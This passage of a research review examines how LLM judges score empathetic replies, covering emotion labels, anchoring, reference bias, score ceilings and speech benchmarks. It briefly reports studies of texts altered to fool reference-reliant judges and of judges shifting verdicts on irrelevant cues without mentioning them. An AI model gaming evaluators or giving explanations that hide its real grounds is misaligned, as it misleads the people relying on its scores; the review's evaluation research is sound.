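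The available references are also not always good. In the birthday conversation, the human listener's last reply is "Cakes! yessss winning.:)". It suits a cheerful chat between strangers, but few people would choose it as a standard for empathy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, found a related problem in open-ended writing. On 12 ordinary kinds of task, a reference helped judges identify the better of two answers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, for example, rose from 69.2% to 74.0%. The researchers then used DeepSeek-R1 to alter texts in ways that exploit a judge's reliance on a reference. In creative writing, where the reference was a model story, DeepSeek-R1 as the judge scored 53% of the altered stories at least half a point higher than before, compared with 8% in a baseline without the attack. In role-play dialogue, where the reference was the original dialogue, the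 rates were 43% and 13%.

These texts were built to fool a judge, so ordinary replies should fool it less often. But a judge with this weakness would reward a generator trained on EmpatheticDialogues for resembling the references, which is part of the problem with BLEU. Qi's decision to leave out the reference reply looks sensible for most empathy studies.

### Earlier scores

When a generator has to revise its reply until it passes, the judge may see the score from an earlier round. This could help the judge check whether the revision fixed a particular fault, provided the score comes with a reason. A score without a reason doesn't help with that check and can pull the new score towards it, an effect called *anchoring*.

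*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 fixed texts, including summaries and short creative pieces. Eight models rated each text many times on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision, gave an attempt number and reported an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

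Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings on average when shown the extra block. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The earlier score may not have caused all of the drop, because the block also told the judge that it was reading a revision. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative text, including the block changed the rating substantially, but the size of the earlier score had almost no effect.

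A second experiment is more relevant here because it used labels. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 commercial messages into three classes by their compliance with a messaging policy. Without an earlier label, it classified 167 correctly. When the prompt included a wrong label as an earlier result, 17 of those 167 answers (10.18%) changed to the wrong label. When the prompt also included an instruction to disregard the earlier result, 7 of 163 (4.29%) changed. The same kind of warning did not reduce the drop in numerical ratings on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it.

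### When judges override what they are given

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and disregard information they should use. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. They told 13 judges to grade by the reference supplied, so an answer of "Lehmann" should have passed.

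Many judges rejected such answers anyway. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on their own knowledge than on the reference. Detailed instructions, worked examples and written reasoning did not solve the problem. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points in every test, so not all judges have this weakness.

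Neither experiment involved emotion labels. No published study appears to have changed the emotion label in a judge's prompt and measured the effect on the scores, so it is uncertain which mistake an empathy judge would make with a wrong label.

In most cases, the judge would probably follow the label over its own reading of the message. It has strong knowledge of science, but only a few sentences to help it guess how a stranger felt. Judges in the swapped-reference study also tended to accept a plausible wrong answer more readily than a random one. By analogy, a judge might accept "excited" for the promotion message but ignore "devastated". If newer judges follow supplied answers more closely, as GPT-5 did, they may also be more likely to follow a bad label.

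### One word for a feeling

Whether the judge should be given the emotion label depends partly on whether the label is right. EmpatheticDialogues labels each conversation with one emotion word, but a speaker who has just been promoted may be proud, relieved that the wait is over, nervous about the new job and guilty about a colleague who missed out. A judge given the label "proud" could mark down a reply that asks about nerves, even if the speaker would have welcomed the question.

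People describe their emotions with many more words than a fixed list allows. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) uses 33,679 Reddit posts whose writers disclosed their own emotions, with 251 different labels. It criticises an older survey, ISEAR, for restricting what participants could express by asking them to describe experiences of seven set emotions. EmpatheticDialogues, with its 32 emotion words, has the same limitation.

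A longer list of emotion labels helps somewhat. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked people to label the same texts using a list of either 11 or 30 emotions. Annotators felt restricted by the choices on 33.5% of texts with the short list and 11.6% with the long one.

Some words on the EmpatheticDialogues list also overlap. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) objects to pairs such as "angry" and "furious", or "sad" and "devastated", and questions whether "prepared" and "faithful" belong on the list. A judge told that the speaker was "furious" may find the reply "That must have made you angry" too weak, though the same reply would fit if the speaker had picked "angry" for the same memory.

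Researchers could give the judge a fuller description instead of the emotion label. *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026) describes speakers' emotional states in free text, and annotators mark every emotion the description contains. Such a description could show, for example, that the speaker was proud but nervous. It would also give the judge even more information that the generator doesn't have.

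### The writer's label and the reader's label

First-party labels have an advantage because people know things about their feelings that they don't put in writing. For the same reason, a reader may be unable to infer the label from the text.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much readers' emotion labels differ from writers' own. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked all the emotions they believed their posts expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

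The comparison uses three measures. Precision is the share of the reader's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Reader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People less similar to the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
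| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

These are averages over the emotions, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two. The models found more of the authors' emotions than people did, but the models' guesses were about as likely to be wrong as people's. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions.

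The task was hard because the list of emotions was long and more than half of the posts included images. The models are also now old, and confusing "annoyance" with "anger" counts as a miss, although a reply to either could be much the same. But Li, Zhou and colleagues asked the people who wrote the posts which emotions the post expressed, not everything they had felt. A label for a private memory, as in EmpatheticDialogues, could be even harder to infer.

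Other comparisons suggest that readers identify the general emotion more reliably than its details. *CAREBench* (2026) contains 500 personal stories labeled both by the person who had the experience and by five outside readers. The most common emotions were similar in both sets of labels, but readers assigned fewer emotions and rated negative ones as slightly less intense. A judge that relies on its own reading might make the same mistake and accept a reply that is too mild.

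*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compares speakers' ratings of their own emotions with listeners' ratings, using a coefficient that equals 1 when the ratings are identical. For 2,411 recordings of acted scenes, the coefficient was 0.78 for how pleasant the emotion was and 0.56 for how activated or calm the speaker felt. Agreement was lower in another dataset, where speakers rated themselves in the moment instead of later, while watching the recording. So first-party labels seem to depend on when the person gives them, and those in EmpatheticDialogues describe memories.

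Outside readers don't necessarily prefer the human label either. Niu and colleagues took texts from three datasets where GPT-4's emotion labels differed from the human ones, and asked new people to compare the labels without saying where the labels came from. These raters preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time. They rated 24.3% of the human labels as inaccurate, against 15.1% of GPT-4's.

In ISEAR, one of the datasets, the human label is the emotion that the writer was asked to describe. Readers preferred GPT-4's label there too, in about 61% of votes. The readers saw only the text, so they were judging which label suited the text, not what the writer had felt. But a generator also has only the text, and a label that seems wrong to most readers is a poor basis for criticising its reply.

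*Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) collects new human labels for standard datasets and, when measuring agreement, counts the original label as one more annotation rather than as the final answer. Results in *ER-EDF* (2026) also hint that a correct label can be unhelpful. The paper describes a speech system that predicts the user's emotion before replying. Replacing its predictions with the gold labels slightly improved the replies on scripted dialogue but made them slightly worse on recordings of acted emotion. According to the paper, the likely reason is that the acted labels were too extreme for the conversation.

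### The case for and against showing the label

The best reason to show the label is that the judge may misread a message in the same way as the generator. She and colleagues give the example of a patient who says, "This doctor does not care about my suffering at all." The patient is angry, so a supporter who answers with sympathy for sadness and loneliness has misjudged the feeling. A judge that also takes the patient to be sad could give the reply a high score, but the label would reveal the mistake.

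GPT-4 showed this confusion in Niu and colleagues' analysis of ISEAR, labelling 260 angry experiences as sad and only 27 sad ones as angry. The pattern did not hold in all three datasets, and current models may behave differently. Still, leaving out the label does not remove the influence of an assumed emotion, because the judge will infer what the speaker feels.

Sometimes the judge needs the label. The human raters in *Sympatheia* heard neutral-sounding questions, so they could not have scored emotional fit without it. The researchers chose the emotion as part of the test, so the label could not be wrong in the way that a label for a real memory can.

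However, a judge that sees the label may reward replies for naming the emotion rather than for showing understanding. If the label is "proud", the reply "You must be so proud" matches it exactly, but "How long had you been working towards it?" might mean more to someone who had tried for years. Judges will favour the first reply if they treat a label as they treat a reference reply.

The label can also bias the judge toward a reply that the message gave no reason to write. This problem is worse when the generator was not given the label. A judge that depends on labels is hard to use outside the laboratory, because people writing to a chatbot rarely choose their emotion from a list.

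For datasets like EmpatheticDialogues, the better default is to leave the label out of the prompt that scores empathy and emotional fit. A researcher who wants to test recognition of the emotion can put that question in a separate prompt, for example:

```
The speaker chose the word "proud" for this experience.
They may have had other feelings too.
Does the reply fit this emotion, conflict with it, or leave it open?
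```

The answer "leave it open" matters because a good question may not imply a particular emotion. Keeping the prompts separate prevents the label from affecting the first score. Nobody has tested this arrangement against human ratings, but it at least lets readers see which part of the result depends on the label.

### Checking how much the label matters

A researcher who does put the label in the main prompt can measure its effect by scoring the same replies several times with different labels. The generator should not write new replies, since these would add differences of their own. For the promotion message, the versions of the judge prompt might be:

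| Version | Extra line in the judge prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | "Speaker's emotion: proud" | The original test |
| Label removed | None | Shows what the gold label adds |
| Near swap | "Speaker's emotion: excited" | Shows whether a small change of word matters |
| Far swap | "Speaker's emotion: devastated" | Shows whether the judge follows a label that contradicts the message |
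| Irrelevant line | "Conversation number: 4182" | Shows the effect of adding any line at all |

The last version answers a question that Kapetanovic and colleagues had to leave open because the block they added changed several things at once. Everything else in the prompt should stay the same. Running each version more than once helps, since a judge may by chance give the same reply a 3 and then a 4.

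For each reply, the researcher subtracts the score without the label from the score with it, and then averages the differences:

label effect = average of (score with gold label − score without label)

The scores for swapped labels need a comparison with the score for the gold label. A judge that uses the label should score congratulations on a promotion much lower when the label is changed to "devastated", because congratulations would be a bad reply if the promotion really had devastated the speaker. But the drop also shows that a wrong label in the dataset would produce a wrong score. A large change between "proud" and "excited" is harder to justify, because most good replies would suit both.

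Fluency offers another test, because the speaker's emotion has no bearing on whether a reply is grammatical. If fluency scores also fall when the judge is shown a wrong label, the label is affecting more than the judge's view of emotional fit.

The researcher should look at the judge's scores rather than rely on its explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues to judge prompts, such as where an answer came from, and found that judges often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. A judge could likewise lower a score because of the word "devastated" but cite a lack of warmth in its explanation.

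An average effect near zero can still hide a change in which generator wins. Suppose that generator A averages 4.2 with the label and 4.0 without it, while generator B averages 3.8 and 4.0. The label raises one score and lowers the other by 0.2, so the overall effect is zero. But two generators that tied without the label are now 0.4 points apart. To catch this, the researcher can compare the gap between the generators in the two versions:

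change in the gap = (A − B with label) − (A − B without label)

These numbers are invented, but a real result like this would mean that A's lead depends entirely on the label. A might recognise emotions better, or it might name them more often. Splitting the replies by whether they contain the emotion word or a close synonym would help distinguish these explanations.

The check takes little work because the replies already exist. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, includes a program that rescores stored results without rerunning the tested model. The program is meant for comparing judge models, but a researcher could adapt the approach to compare labels.

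## What happens when the judge knows the emotion and the generator does not

Someone who says "My sister moves to Tokyo tomorrow" could be sad to see her go or delighted for her. A generator given only this sentence has to pick a tone. A judge given the label "sad" will mark down a cheerful reply that a judge given the label "happy" would give full marks.

### Reasons for hiding the label

Researchers such as Rashkin and colleagues hide the label from the generator mainly to make the task realistic, because people seldom open a conversation by naming their emotion. Hiding it also keeps comparisons with the human listeners fair, since they did not see the label either.

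A generator that has the label can also repeat it without understanding much. *The Effect of Emotional Explicitness on Cognitive and Affective Empathy* (Uzun, 2026) compared replies to the same situations, described with and without a closing sentence such as "I felt really guilty." The exact emotion word appeared in 23 of 48 replies when the description included that sentence and in 5 of 48 when it did not.

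All three reasons for hiding the label concern the generator. Researchers show the judge the label to catch replies that misread the speaker. Hiding the label from the generator while showing it to the judge lowers the best expected score any generator can achieve.

### The score ceiling

Let x be the message, e the speaker's emotion and y a reply. Write p(e|x) for the probability that someone who sends x feels e, and s(y,e) for the score the judge gives reply y when the label is e. A generator without the label has to choose one reply for everyone who might have sent x, so its best expected score is

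ceiling without the label = max over y of Σ p(e|x) s(y,e)

where the sum runs over the emotions. A generator with the label can choose a different reply for each emotion:

ceiling with the label = Σ p(e|x) max over y of s(y,e)

The second ceiling is never lower than the first. Any single reply the first generator picks scores at most as high under each emotion as the best reply for that emotion, so its average score across emotions can't be higher either. The two ceilings are equal only if one reply is best for every emotion the speaker might have. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. A better generator can't remove this difference, because the missing information isn't in its input.

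For the Tokyo message, suppose that the speaker is sad with probability 0.6 and happy with probability 0.4, and that the judge scores three possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Score if sad | Score if happy | Expected score (60% sad) | Expected score (80% sad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Congratulating | 1 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Open question | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
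| Best reply for each label | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If 60% of speakers are sad, the best of these replies for a generator without the label is to ask how the speaker feels about the move, which scores 3.5 out of 5. A generator with the label would score 5. Someone reading the results might mistake 3.5 for a mediocre performance.

The same arithmetic helps separate the causes of a low score. A generator that always congratulates averages 2.6, which is 2.4 points below full marks. Missing information accounts for 1.5 of those points, and the generator's poor choice accounts for the other 0.9.

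If 80% of the speakers in the test set are sad, a generator that always comforts averages 4.2, while one that always asks averages 3.5. Comforting ranks higher whenever the share of sad speakers, p, is above 62.5%, the point where 5p + 1(1 − p) equals 3.5, even though it offers sympathy to every happy speaker. The average score doesn't show these failures, so researchers should also report how many replies score 1 or 2. In this example, that would be 20% for comforting and none for asking.

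These results depend heavily on how the judge scores questions. If the open question earned 4.5, the gap between the ceilings would shrink to 0.5 in the 60% case, and comforting would win only above 87.5%. Hiding the label should therefore lower scores less under a rubric such as EPITOME, which counts exploration as a form of empathy, than under one that rewards only naming and validating a feeling. A reply that also acknowledges the event, such as "That's a big day for both of you. Are you excited for her, or dreading it?", would probably score higher than a bare question under either label.

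Uncertainty about the emotion only greatly lowers the best score the generator can get when the possible emotions call for different replies. The person with the promotion might have chosen "proud", "joyful" or "excited", and a reader is unlikely to guess which. Warm congratulations suit all three, so the generator loses almost nothing.

The label may not determine which reply is best, either. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) argue that messages with the same broad emotion label can need different responses, such as reassurance or careful questioning. A sad speaker might prefer a question. The 5 in the example is therefore an idealised upper limit, even for a generator that has the label.

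This risk applies to EmpatheticDialogues because the first message may not make the labelled emotion explicit. *From Encoding to Generation* suggests checking labels against individual messages or giving the model the full situation. No published work seems to have calculated how much hiding the label lowers the highest score a generator can reach on this dataset.

A researcher could roughly estimate both ceilings by filling in a table like the one above. About ten readers guess the emotion from the message alone, and the distribution of their guesses approximates p(e|x). A model then writes one reply for each plausible emotion, plus one that asks an open question, and the judge scores every reply under every label. The estimate may be off because readers' guesses can differ from what speakers feel, the recorded labels can be wrong, and the best reply may be missing from the candidates. A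 researcher could still use it to identify messages that are too ambiguous for a fair hidden-label test.

### An experiment that hid facts about the user

No study appears to have compared these arrangements using emotion labels. The closest experiment, in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), concerns facts about the user and what they want from an answer. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure.

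Malaviya and colleagues started with 3,580 queries from five datasets and kept the 1,881 that three language models agreed needed more context. A model wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions per query, each with a set of possible answers. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question, keeping the answers consistent. These answers describe an invented user, so they can't misstate a real person's needs. People who checked a sample of 154 queries found about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

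Three pairs of models answered the queries, and judges chose the better answer or declared a tie. In one condition neither the generators nor the judges had the context, in another only the judges did, and in the third both did. Five language models other than the two being compared judged each pair. Three people also judged each of 100 queries per pair and condition. The majority vote decided the winner, and the win rates exclude queries without a majority.

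| Pair (first vs second) | Who had the context | Model judges: first / second | Human judges: first / second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet vs Llama-3.1-405B | Nobody | 47.36% / 47.07% | 58.75% / 37.50% |
| | Judge only | 44.86% / 54.57% | 45.88% / 36.47% |
| | Both | 75.29% / 24.49% | 55.55% / 24.44% |
| GPT-4o vs Gemini-1.5-Flash | Nobody | 39.07% / 53.00% | 40.24% / 48.78% |
| | Judge only | 53.69% / 46.04% | 40.86% / 50.54% |
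| | Both | 68.05% / 31.79% | 52.75% / 32.97% |
| Gemma-2-27B vs Jamba-1.5-Large | Nobody | 55.16% / 39.16% | 38.82% / 54.12% |
| | Judge only | 46.65% / 52.91% | 36.67% / 50.00% |
| | Both | 63.89% / 35.93% | 49.43% / 34.48% |

When only the judges had the context, the model judges preferred Llama to Claude by about ten points. When the generators also had the context, Claude won three quarters of the comparisons. The order of Gemma and Jamba also reversed, and GPT-4o's lead over Gemini grew from about 8 points to 36.

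Llama won the middle, judge-only condition, in which neither model knew anything about the invented user. The judges were therefore rewarding whichever standard answer happened to suit that person. Claude was much better at adapting once it had the facts, so a researcher who wanted a model that responds to its users would have picked the wrong one if they had run only this test.

The human results are less dramatic. Giving context to the human judges alone never changed which model was ahead. When the generators also had the context, the lead reversed in two of the three pairs, but Claude still led Llama. With about 100 queries per comparison, a ten-point lead could easily be chance, so the human figures are weak evidence for the smaller shifts. People also declared more ties when both judges and generators had the context, up to 20% for Claude and Llama. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that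 people saw no clear winner when both answers used the context well, while model judges checked the answers against it item by item and magnified small differences.

Agreement among the judges makes the problem harder to spot. Agreement here is the average share of votes that match the majority, with no correction for chance. Giving context only to the model judges raised agreement from 68.0% to 78.3% for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 64.0% to 74.6% for Claude and Llama, and from 73.2% to 81.0% for Gemma and Jamba. For two of the three pairs, agreement was lower when the generators had the context too (74.5% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 75.9% for Gemma and Jamba). Human agreement rose by three to five points, which could be chance.

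Judges given the same facts tend to identify the same omissions, whether or not the generator could have avoided them. Five judges told that the Tokyo speaker is sad would all mark down a reply that offers congratulations. High agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that a hidden-label test is fair.

Context improved the judging in one respect. When judges had context, the share of their reasons that concerned surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and they wrote more about content. Emotion labels might similarly lead judges to focus less on surface features and more on the speaker, though the experiment did not test this.

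The judge-only condition also has a legitimate use, which Malaviya and colleagues call "implicit context discovery". They had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate GPT-4o's standard answers for different kinds of user, and the answers seemed to fit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. Gemini's ratings had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income finding is uncertain. The same method could reveal which emotion a generator assumes by default. If its replies to ambiguous messages average 4.5 when the judge is given the label "sad" and 2 when given "happy", the generator is treating most speakers as sad.

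All the generators in this experiment are now old. Newer models may ask about blood pressure more often or cover both possibilities in one answer, and either would reduce the penalty for not knowing the emotion.

### Later experiments on safety

Two more recent studies gave a judge information about the user and rescored the same replies. Both measure the safety of advice, and neither repeats the comparison between pairs of models.

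Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (*Safe for Whom?*, 2025) tested health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once without the profile and once with it. When o3 saw the profile, the score for highly vulnerable clients fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while the score for clients with low vulnerability stayed level or rose slightly.

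In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five of the 14 facts in each profile to the user's question, so that the generator had some of the judge's information. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to nearly 4, but a gap of about one point remained. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that users said they would be most likely to mention.

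Kempermann and colleagues conclude that realistic disclosure by users is not enough to close the gap. But even with five facts in the question, the generator lacked nine that the judge had. The remaining one-point gap could reflect those missing facts or the generator's failure to use the five it had. Giving the generator the whole profile would have distinguished between these explanations. The researchers also did not check the judge against human experts.

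The second study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), collected real chat histories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated ChatGPT's replies twice, the second time with a profile drawn from the same user's earlier chats. With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk were then rated high-risk. Conversations about emotional wellbeing shifted more than most, by 14 to 24 points. In India, their high-risk share rose from 40.7% to 61.7%.

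Part of this rise may occur because reading a list of illnesses makes the judge more likely to flag danger. Rescoring the replies with another user's profile would show how much.

This design is fairer than hiding an emotion label because the user had already typed the information into ChatGPT, so a system with access to earlier chats could have used it. It is reasonable to criticise such a system for ignoring a disclosed eating disorder. But the conversations go back to December 2022, and it is unclear how often ChatGPT could read the earlier ones. When a crowdworker picks an emotion word from a list, the generator usually has no way to identify it unless the message reveals it or the speaker can answer a question.

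### Lucky guesses and what training would teach

"You must be heartbroken" is a bold reply to the Tokyo message. The judge may give it a 5 for insight if the label is "sad", but the same words look careless if the label is "happy". The generator had the same evidence in both cases, so the difference in score is due to luck.

Showing the judge the emotion label undermines rules against mind-reading, like the one in Fu and colleagues' rubric. A judge given the label "sad" can easily accept a reply's claim that the speaker is sad, even when the message does not support it. One remedy is to have the judge decide whether the conversation supports the claim, then show it the label in a separate prompt.

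Another remedy is to score each reply under every plausible label and average the scores, weighted by p(e|x). If the judge scores the heartbroken reply like the comforting one in the table, it would get 3.4 regardless of which speaker was in the dataset. This requires more calls to the judge and an estimate of the probabilities, but it removes a lot of noise. Under a single label, the comforting reply gets either 5 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Over 100 such messages, its average would still vary by about 0.2 from one sample of speakers to another, which is twice the 0.1-point difference between comforting and asking.

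The consequences are more serious when developers use the scores as rewards in training. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. If 80% of the speakers behind ambiguous messages are sad, comforting scores higher on average than asking, and training should teach the generator to stop asking. It would then keep comforting without asking, even with users among whom happiness is more common. If 60% are sad, asking scores slightly higher, but training may not detect the 0.1-point difference, which would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 1,500 scored comforting replies.

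These predictions follow from the arithmetic, and no published experiment on empathy scores seems to have tested them. A simple safeguard is to count, before and after training, how often the generator responds to ambiguous messages with a question.

### Leakage through the situation description

Some researchers withhold the emotion label from the generator but supply the speaker's written description of the situation, which may reveal the label. Jin and colleagues' system, for example, receives the situation as part of its input but none of their emotion annotations when it writes a reply.

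Qi's figures suggest how much the situation reveals about the speaker's emotion. Empathetic dialogue systems often predict this emotion as a side task, choosing among the 32 labels in EmpatheticDialogues. CEM, an older system that works from the conversation, gets 39.1% right. Qi's own system, DCC, also uses the situation and gets 46.1%. Two others that use it, SDAM and IAMM, reach 52.5% and 55.9%. One situation in the test data, "anxious awaiting son to start college", states the emotion directly.

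Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The systems are built differently, and a situation can contain useful facts about events as well as the emotion word. When Qi removed the part of DCC that combines information from the two sources while interpreting the dialogue, accuracy fell to 36.6%, though this comes from a single training run.

The comparison between DCC and CEM is also uneven because the judges assessed whether each reply was relevant to the situation and the conversation, and only DCC had seen both. Its clear win on relevance may partly reflect that advantage. On empathy, the model judge found no clear winner. Three human annotators preferred DCC on 48 of 100 items and CEM on 37, but that lead could also be due to chance, and their agreement with one another was barely above chance level. Better label prediction therefore did not clearly improve empathy.

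When only one of two generators is given the emotion label, that difference alone can determine which one scores higher. In the Tokyo example, a generator with the label can average 5, while one without it can expect at most 3.5. A generator that writes clumsily and averages 4 with the label would still outscore the best possible generator without it.

Training data can create a milder version of the same advantage. Li and colleagues trained their system on 17,802 conversations with emotion labels and hid the labels only during testing. A system trained this way can learn which emotions usually accompany which messages in this dataset. A general-purpose model may not know that four fifths of the speakers in a certain kind of conversation are sad, so it asks a question and scores 3.5, while the trained system comforts the speaker and scores 4.2. What the trained system has learned will not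 carry over to people unlike the crowdworkers, though some would still call it legitimate learning.

Researchers can prevent the more obvious leaks by giving every system the same input and stating whether it includes the situation. They can also search the situations for the emotion word and its variants, such as "anxiety" for "anxious", and report results separately for the items that contain one.

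### Giving the generator the label

If generators do worse because they lack the emotion label, giving them the label should improve their replies. The most direct evidence comes from Uzun's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, which adapted 24 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, half of them positive. In one, a driver sees a turtle on the road, can't stop, and hopes it survived. A second, explicit version of each situation adds a sentence naming the emotion. Two small open models, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, replied to both versions of every situation without any instruction to be empathetic. Sixteen people rated the replies from 0 to 10, with four ratings for each reply.

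| Generator | Cognitive empathy: emotion implied | Cognitive empathy: emotion named | Affective empathy: emotion implied | Affective empathy: emotion named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 5.45 | 6.31 | 4.17 | 5.38 |
| OLMo-3 | 6.38 | 7.31 | 6.26 | 7.22 |

Naming the emotion raised the ratings by about 0.9 to 1.2 points, and the effect was statistically significant for both kinds of empathy. OLMo-3 gained about as much as the older OLMo-2. OLMo-3 without the emotion word still scored higher than OLMo-2 with it, slightly for cognitive empathy and clearly for affective empathy.

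Some of the gain may come from repeating the emotion word. A rater who has just read "I felt really guilty" may take a reply containing "guilty" as a sign of understanding. Uzun raises this possibility and points out that replies with the same emotion word can still differ greatly in warmth and detail. Within the explicit condition, comparing the ratings of replies with and without the exact word would give some idea of how much repetition matters.

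The raters read the situation text along with each reply, so in the explicit condition they also knew the emotion. The experiment therefore compares replies for which neither the generator nor the raters had the label with replies for which both did. It cannot show whether the replies would have seemed better to someone who had not read the extra sentence. Agreement among raters was poor for cognitive empathy in three of the four groups, and somewhat better for affective empathy. The result is promising but needs repeating with larger, current models, which may infer guilt from the turtle story without being told.

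In the speech system *ER-EDF*, giving the generator a predicted emotion label alone brought almost no benefit. On recordings of acted emotion, replies scored −0.0225 on an automatic empathy measure with the label and −0.0224 with an ordinary empathetic prompt. Adding rules for how to respond, such as when to reassure, raised the score to 0.0011 without an emotion label and to 0.0122 with one. Knowing the emotion seems to help most when the generator also has guidance on how to respond. These differences are small and should be interpreted with caution, because the measure matched human preferences in about 75% of comparisons.

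*CAPE* (2024), which describes a Chinese dataset for emotional dialogue, reports that giving a trained model the correct emotion label significantly improved its replies. The replies became more similar to the reference replies, with BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, rising from 26.46 to 29.82. This is weak evidence about empathy because BLEU is a poor measure of it. The label also seems to describe the emotion that the reply should express, as in older emotional-dialogue systems, and not the emotion of the person it answers.

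### The question each arrangement answers

| Who has the label | Question the score answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Does the reply suit what a reader can gather from the conversation? | Generator and judge may misread the speaker in the same way |
| Judge only | Does the reply fit the recorded emotion, whether by inference or by luck? | Ambiguous messages lower the ceiling |
| Generator only | Does knowing the emotion produce replies that seem better to a reader who doesn't know it? | A correct reply may look presumptuous |
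| Both | How well does the generator respond to an emotion it has been told? | Repeating the label may earn credit, and the test does not cover recognition |

The first arrangement is usually the most relevant test for a chatbot whose users won't state their emotions. The second can test perception fairly if the researcher keeps only messages whose emotion most readers can identify. The fourth is more realistic for a system that receives a reliable emotion label from another source, such as a form the user has filled in.

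A researcher can also run all four combinations on the same messages, which takes two sets of replies and two scores for each reply. When the judge sees the label, the difference between the two sets estimates how much the generator gains from knowing the emotion. When the judge doesn't see it, the difference shows whether an uninformed reader would notice any gain. These results can differ. For example, a generator told that the Tokyo speaker is sad may write "I'm so sorry, you must be dreading tomorrow." A judge with the label might give that a 5, while a judge without it could reasonably object that nobody had mentioned dread.

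## Speech systems and simulated users, where the hidden emotion can be found out

If someone says "My sister moves to Tokyo tomorrow" in a choked voice, a voice assistant that replies with congratulations has missed evidence in the audio. A text chatbot can't hear the speaker, but it can ask how the person feels and use the answer in its next reply. In both cases the system can find out the emotion, so a judge with the label "sad" can fairly mark down a cheerful reply. Because the evidence makes sadness much more likely than happiness, a generator without the label can score nearly as high as one with it.

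This only works if there is evidence of the emotion to find. A flat recording of the Tokyo sentence reveals no more than the written words, and being able to ask a question doesn't help if the test ends after one reply.

### What speech tests give the generator and the judge

In *Empathy Omni*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a voice assistant on 1,000 emotional queries. *Sympatheia* has an automatic evaluation as well as the human one described earlier. One setting states the user's emotion in the assistant's prompt, and another leaves it in the user's speech. In *EchoChat*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present EchoEval, a benchmark that gives separate scores for recognising the user's state, reasoning about what the user needs, and replying.

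| Test | Generator receives | Judge receives | Can the judge assess tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy Omni | Spoken query | The query, its emotion label, a transcript of the reply, and a recogniser's guess at the reply's emotion | Only through the guess |
| Sympatheia, emotion stated | Neutral spoken query and the target emotion | Target emotion and the reply's audio | Yes |
| Sympatheia, emotion in the speech | Expressive spoken query | User's emotion and the reply's audio | Yes |
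| EchoEval | Query recorded by an actor | Reference notes on the user's emotion and needs, the system's written answers, and the reply's audio | Yes, with a separate score |

The recogniser is a program that guesses an emotion from a recording. *OSUM-EChat* (2025) gives its judge nearly the same inputs as Empathy Omni, so this design is not unusual.

### How much the label adds to expressive speech

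*Sympatheia* tested its assistant with and without the target emotion in the prompt. The judge, Qwen3-Omni, received that emotion in both cases and scored the replies from 1 to 5.

| Spoken queries | Emotion in the prompt | No emotion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, synthetic voice | 4.37 | 1.88 |
| Neutral, real recordings | 4.22 | 1.69 |
| Expressive, synthetic voice | 4.85 | 4.74 |

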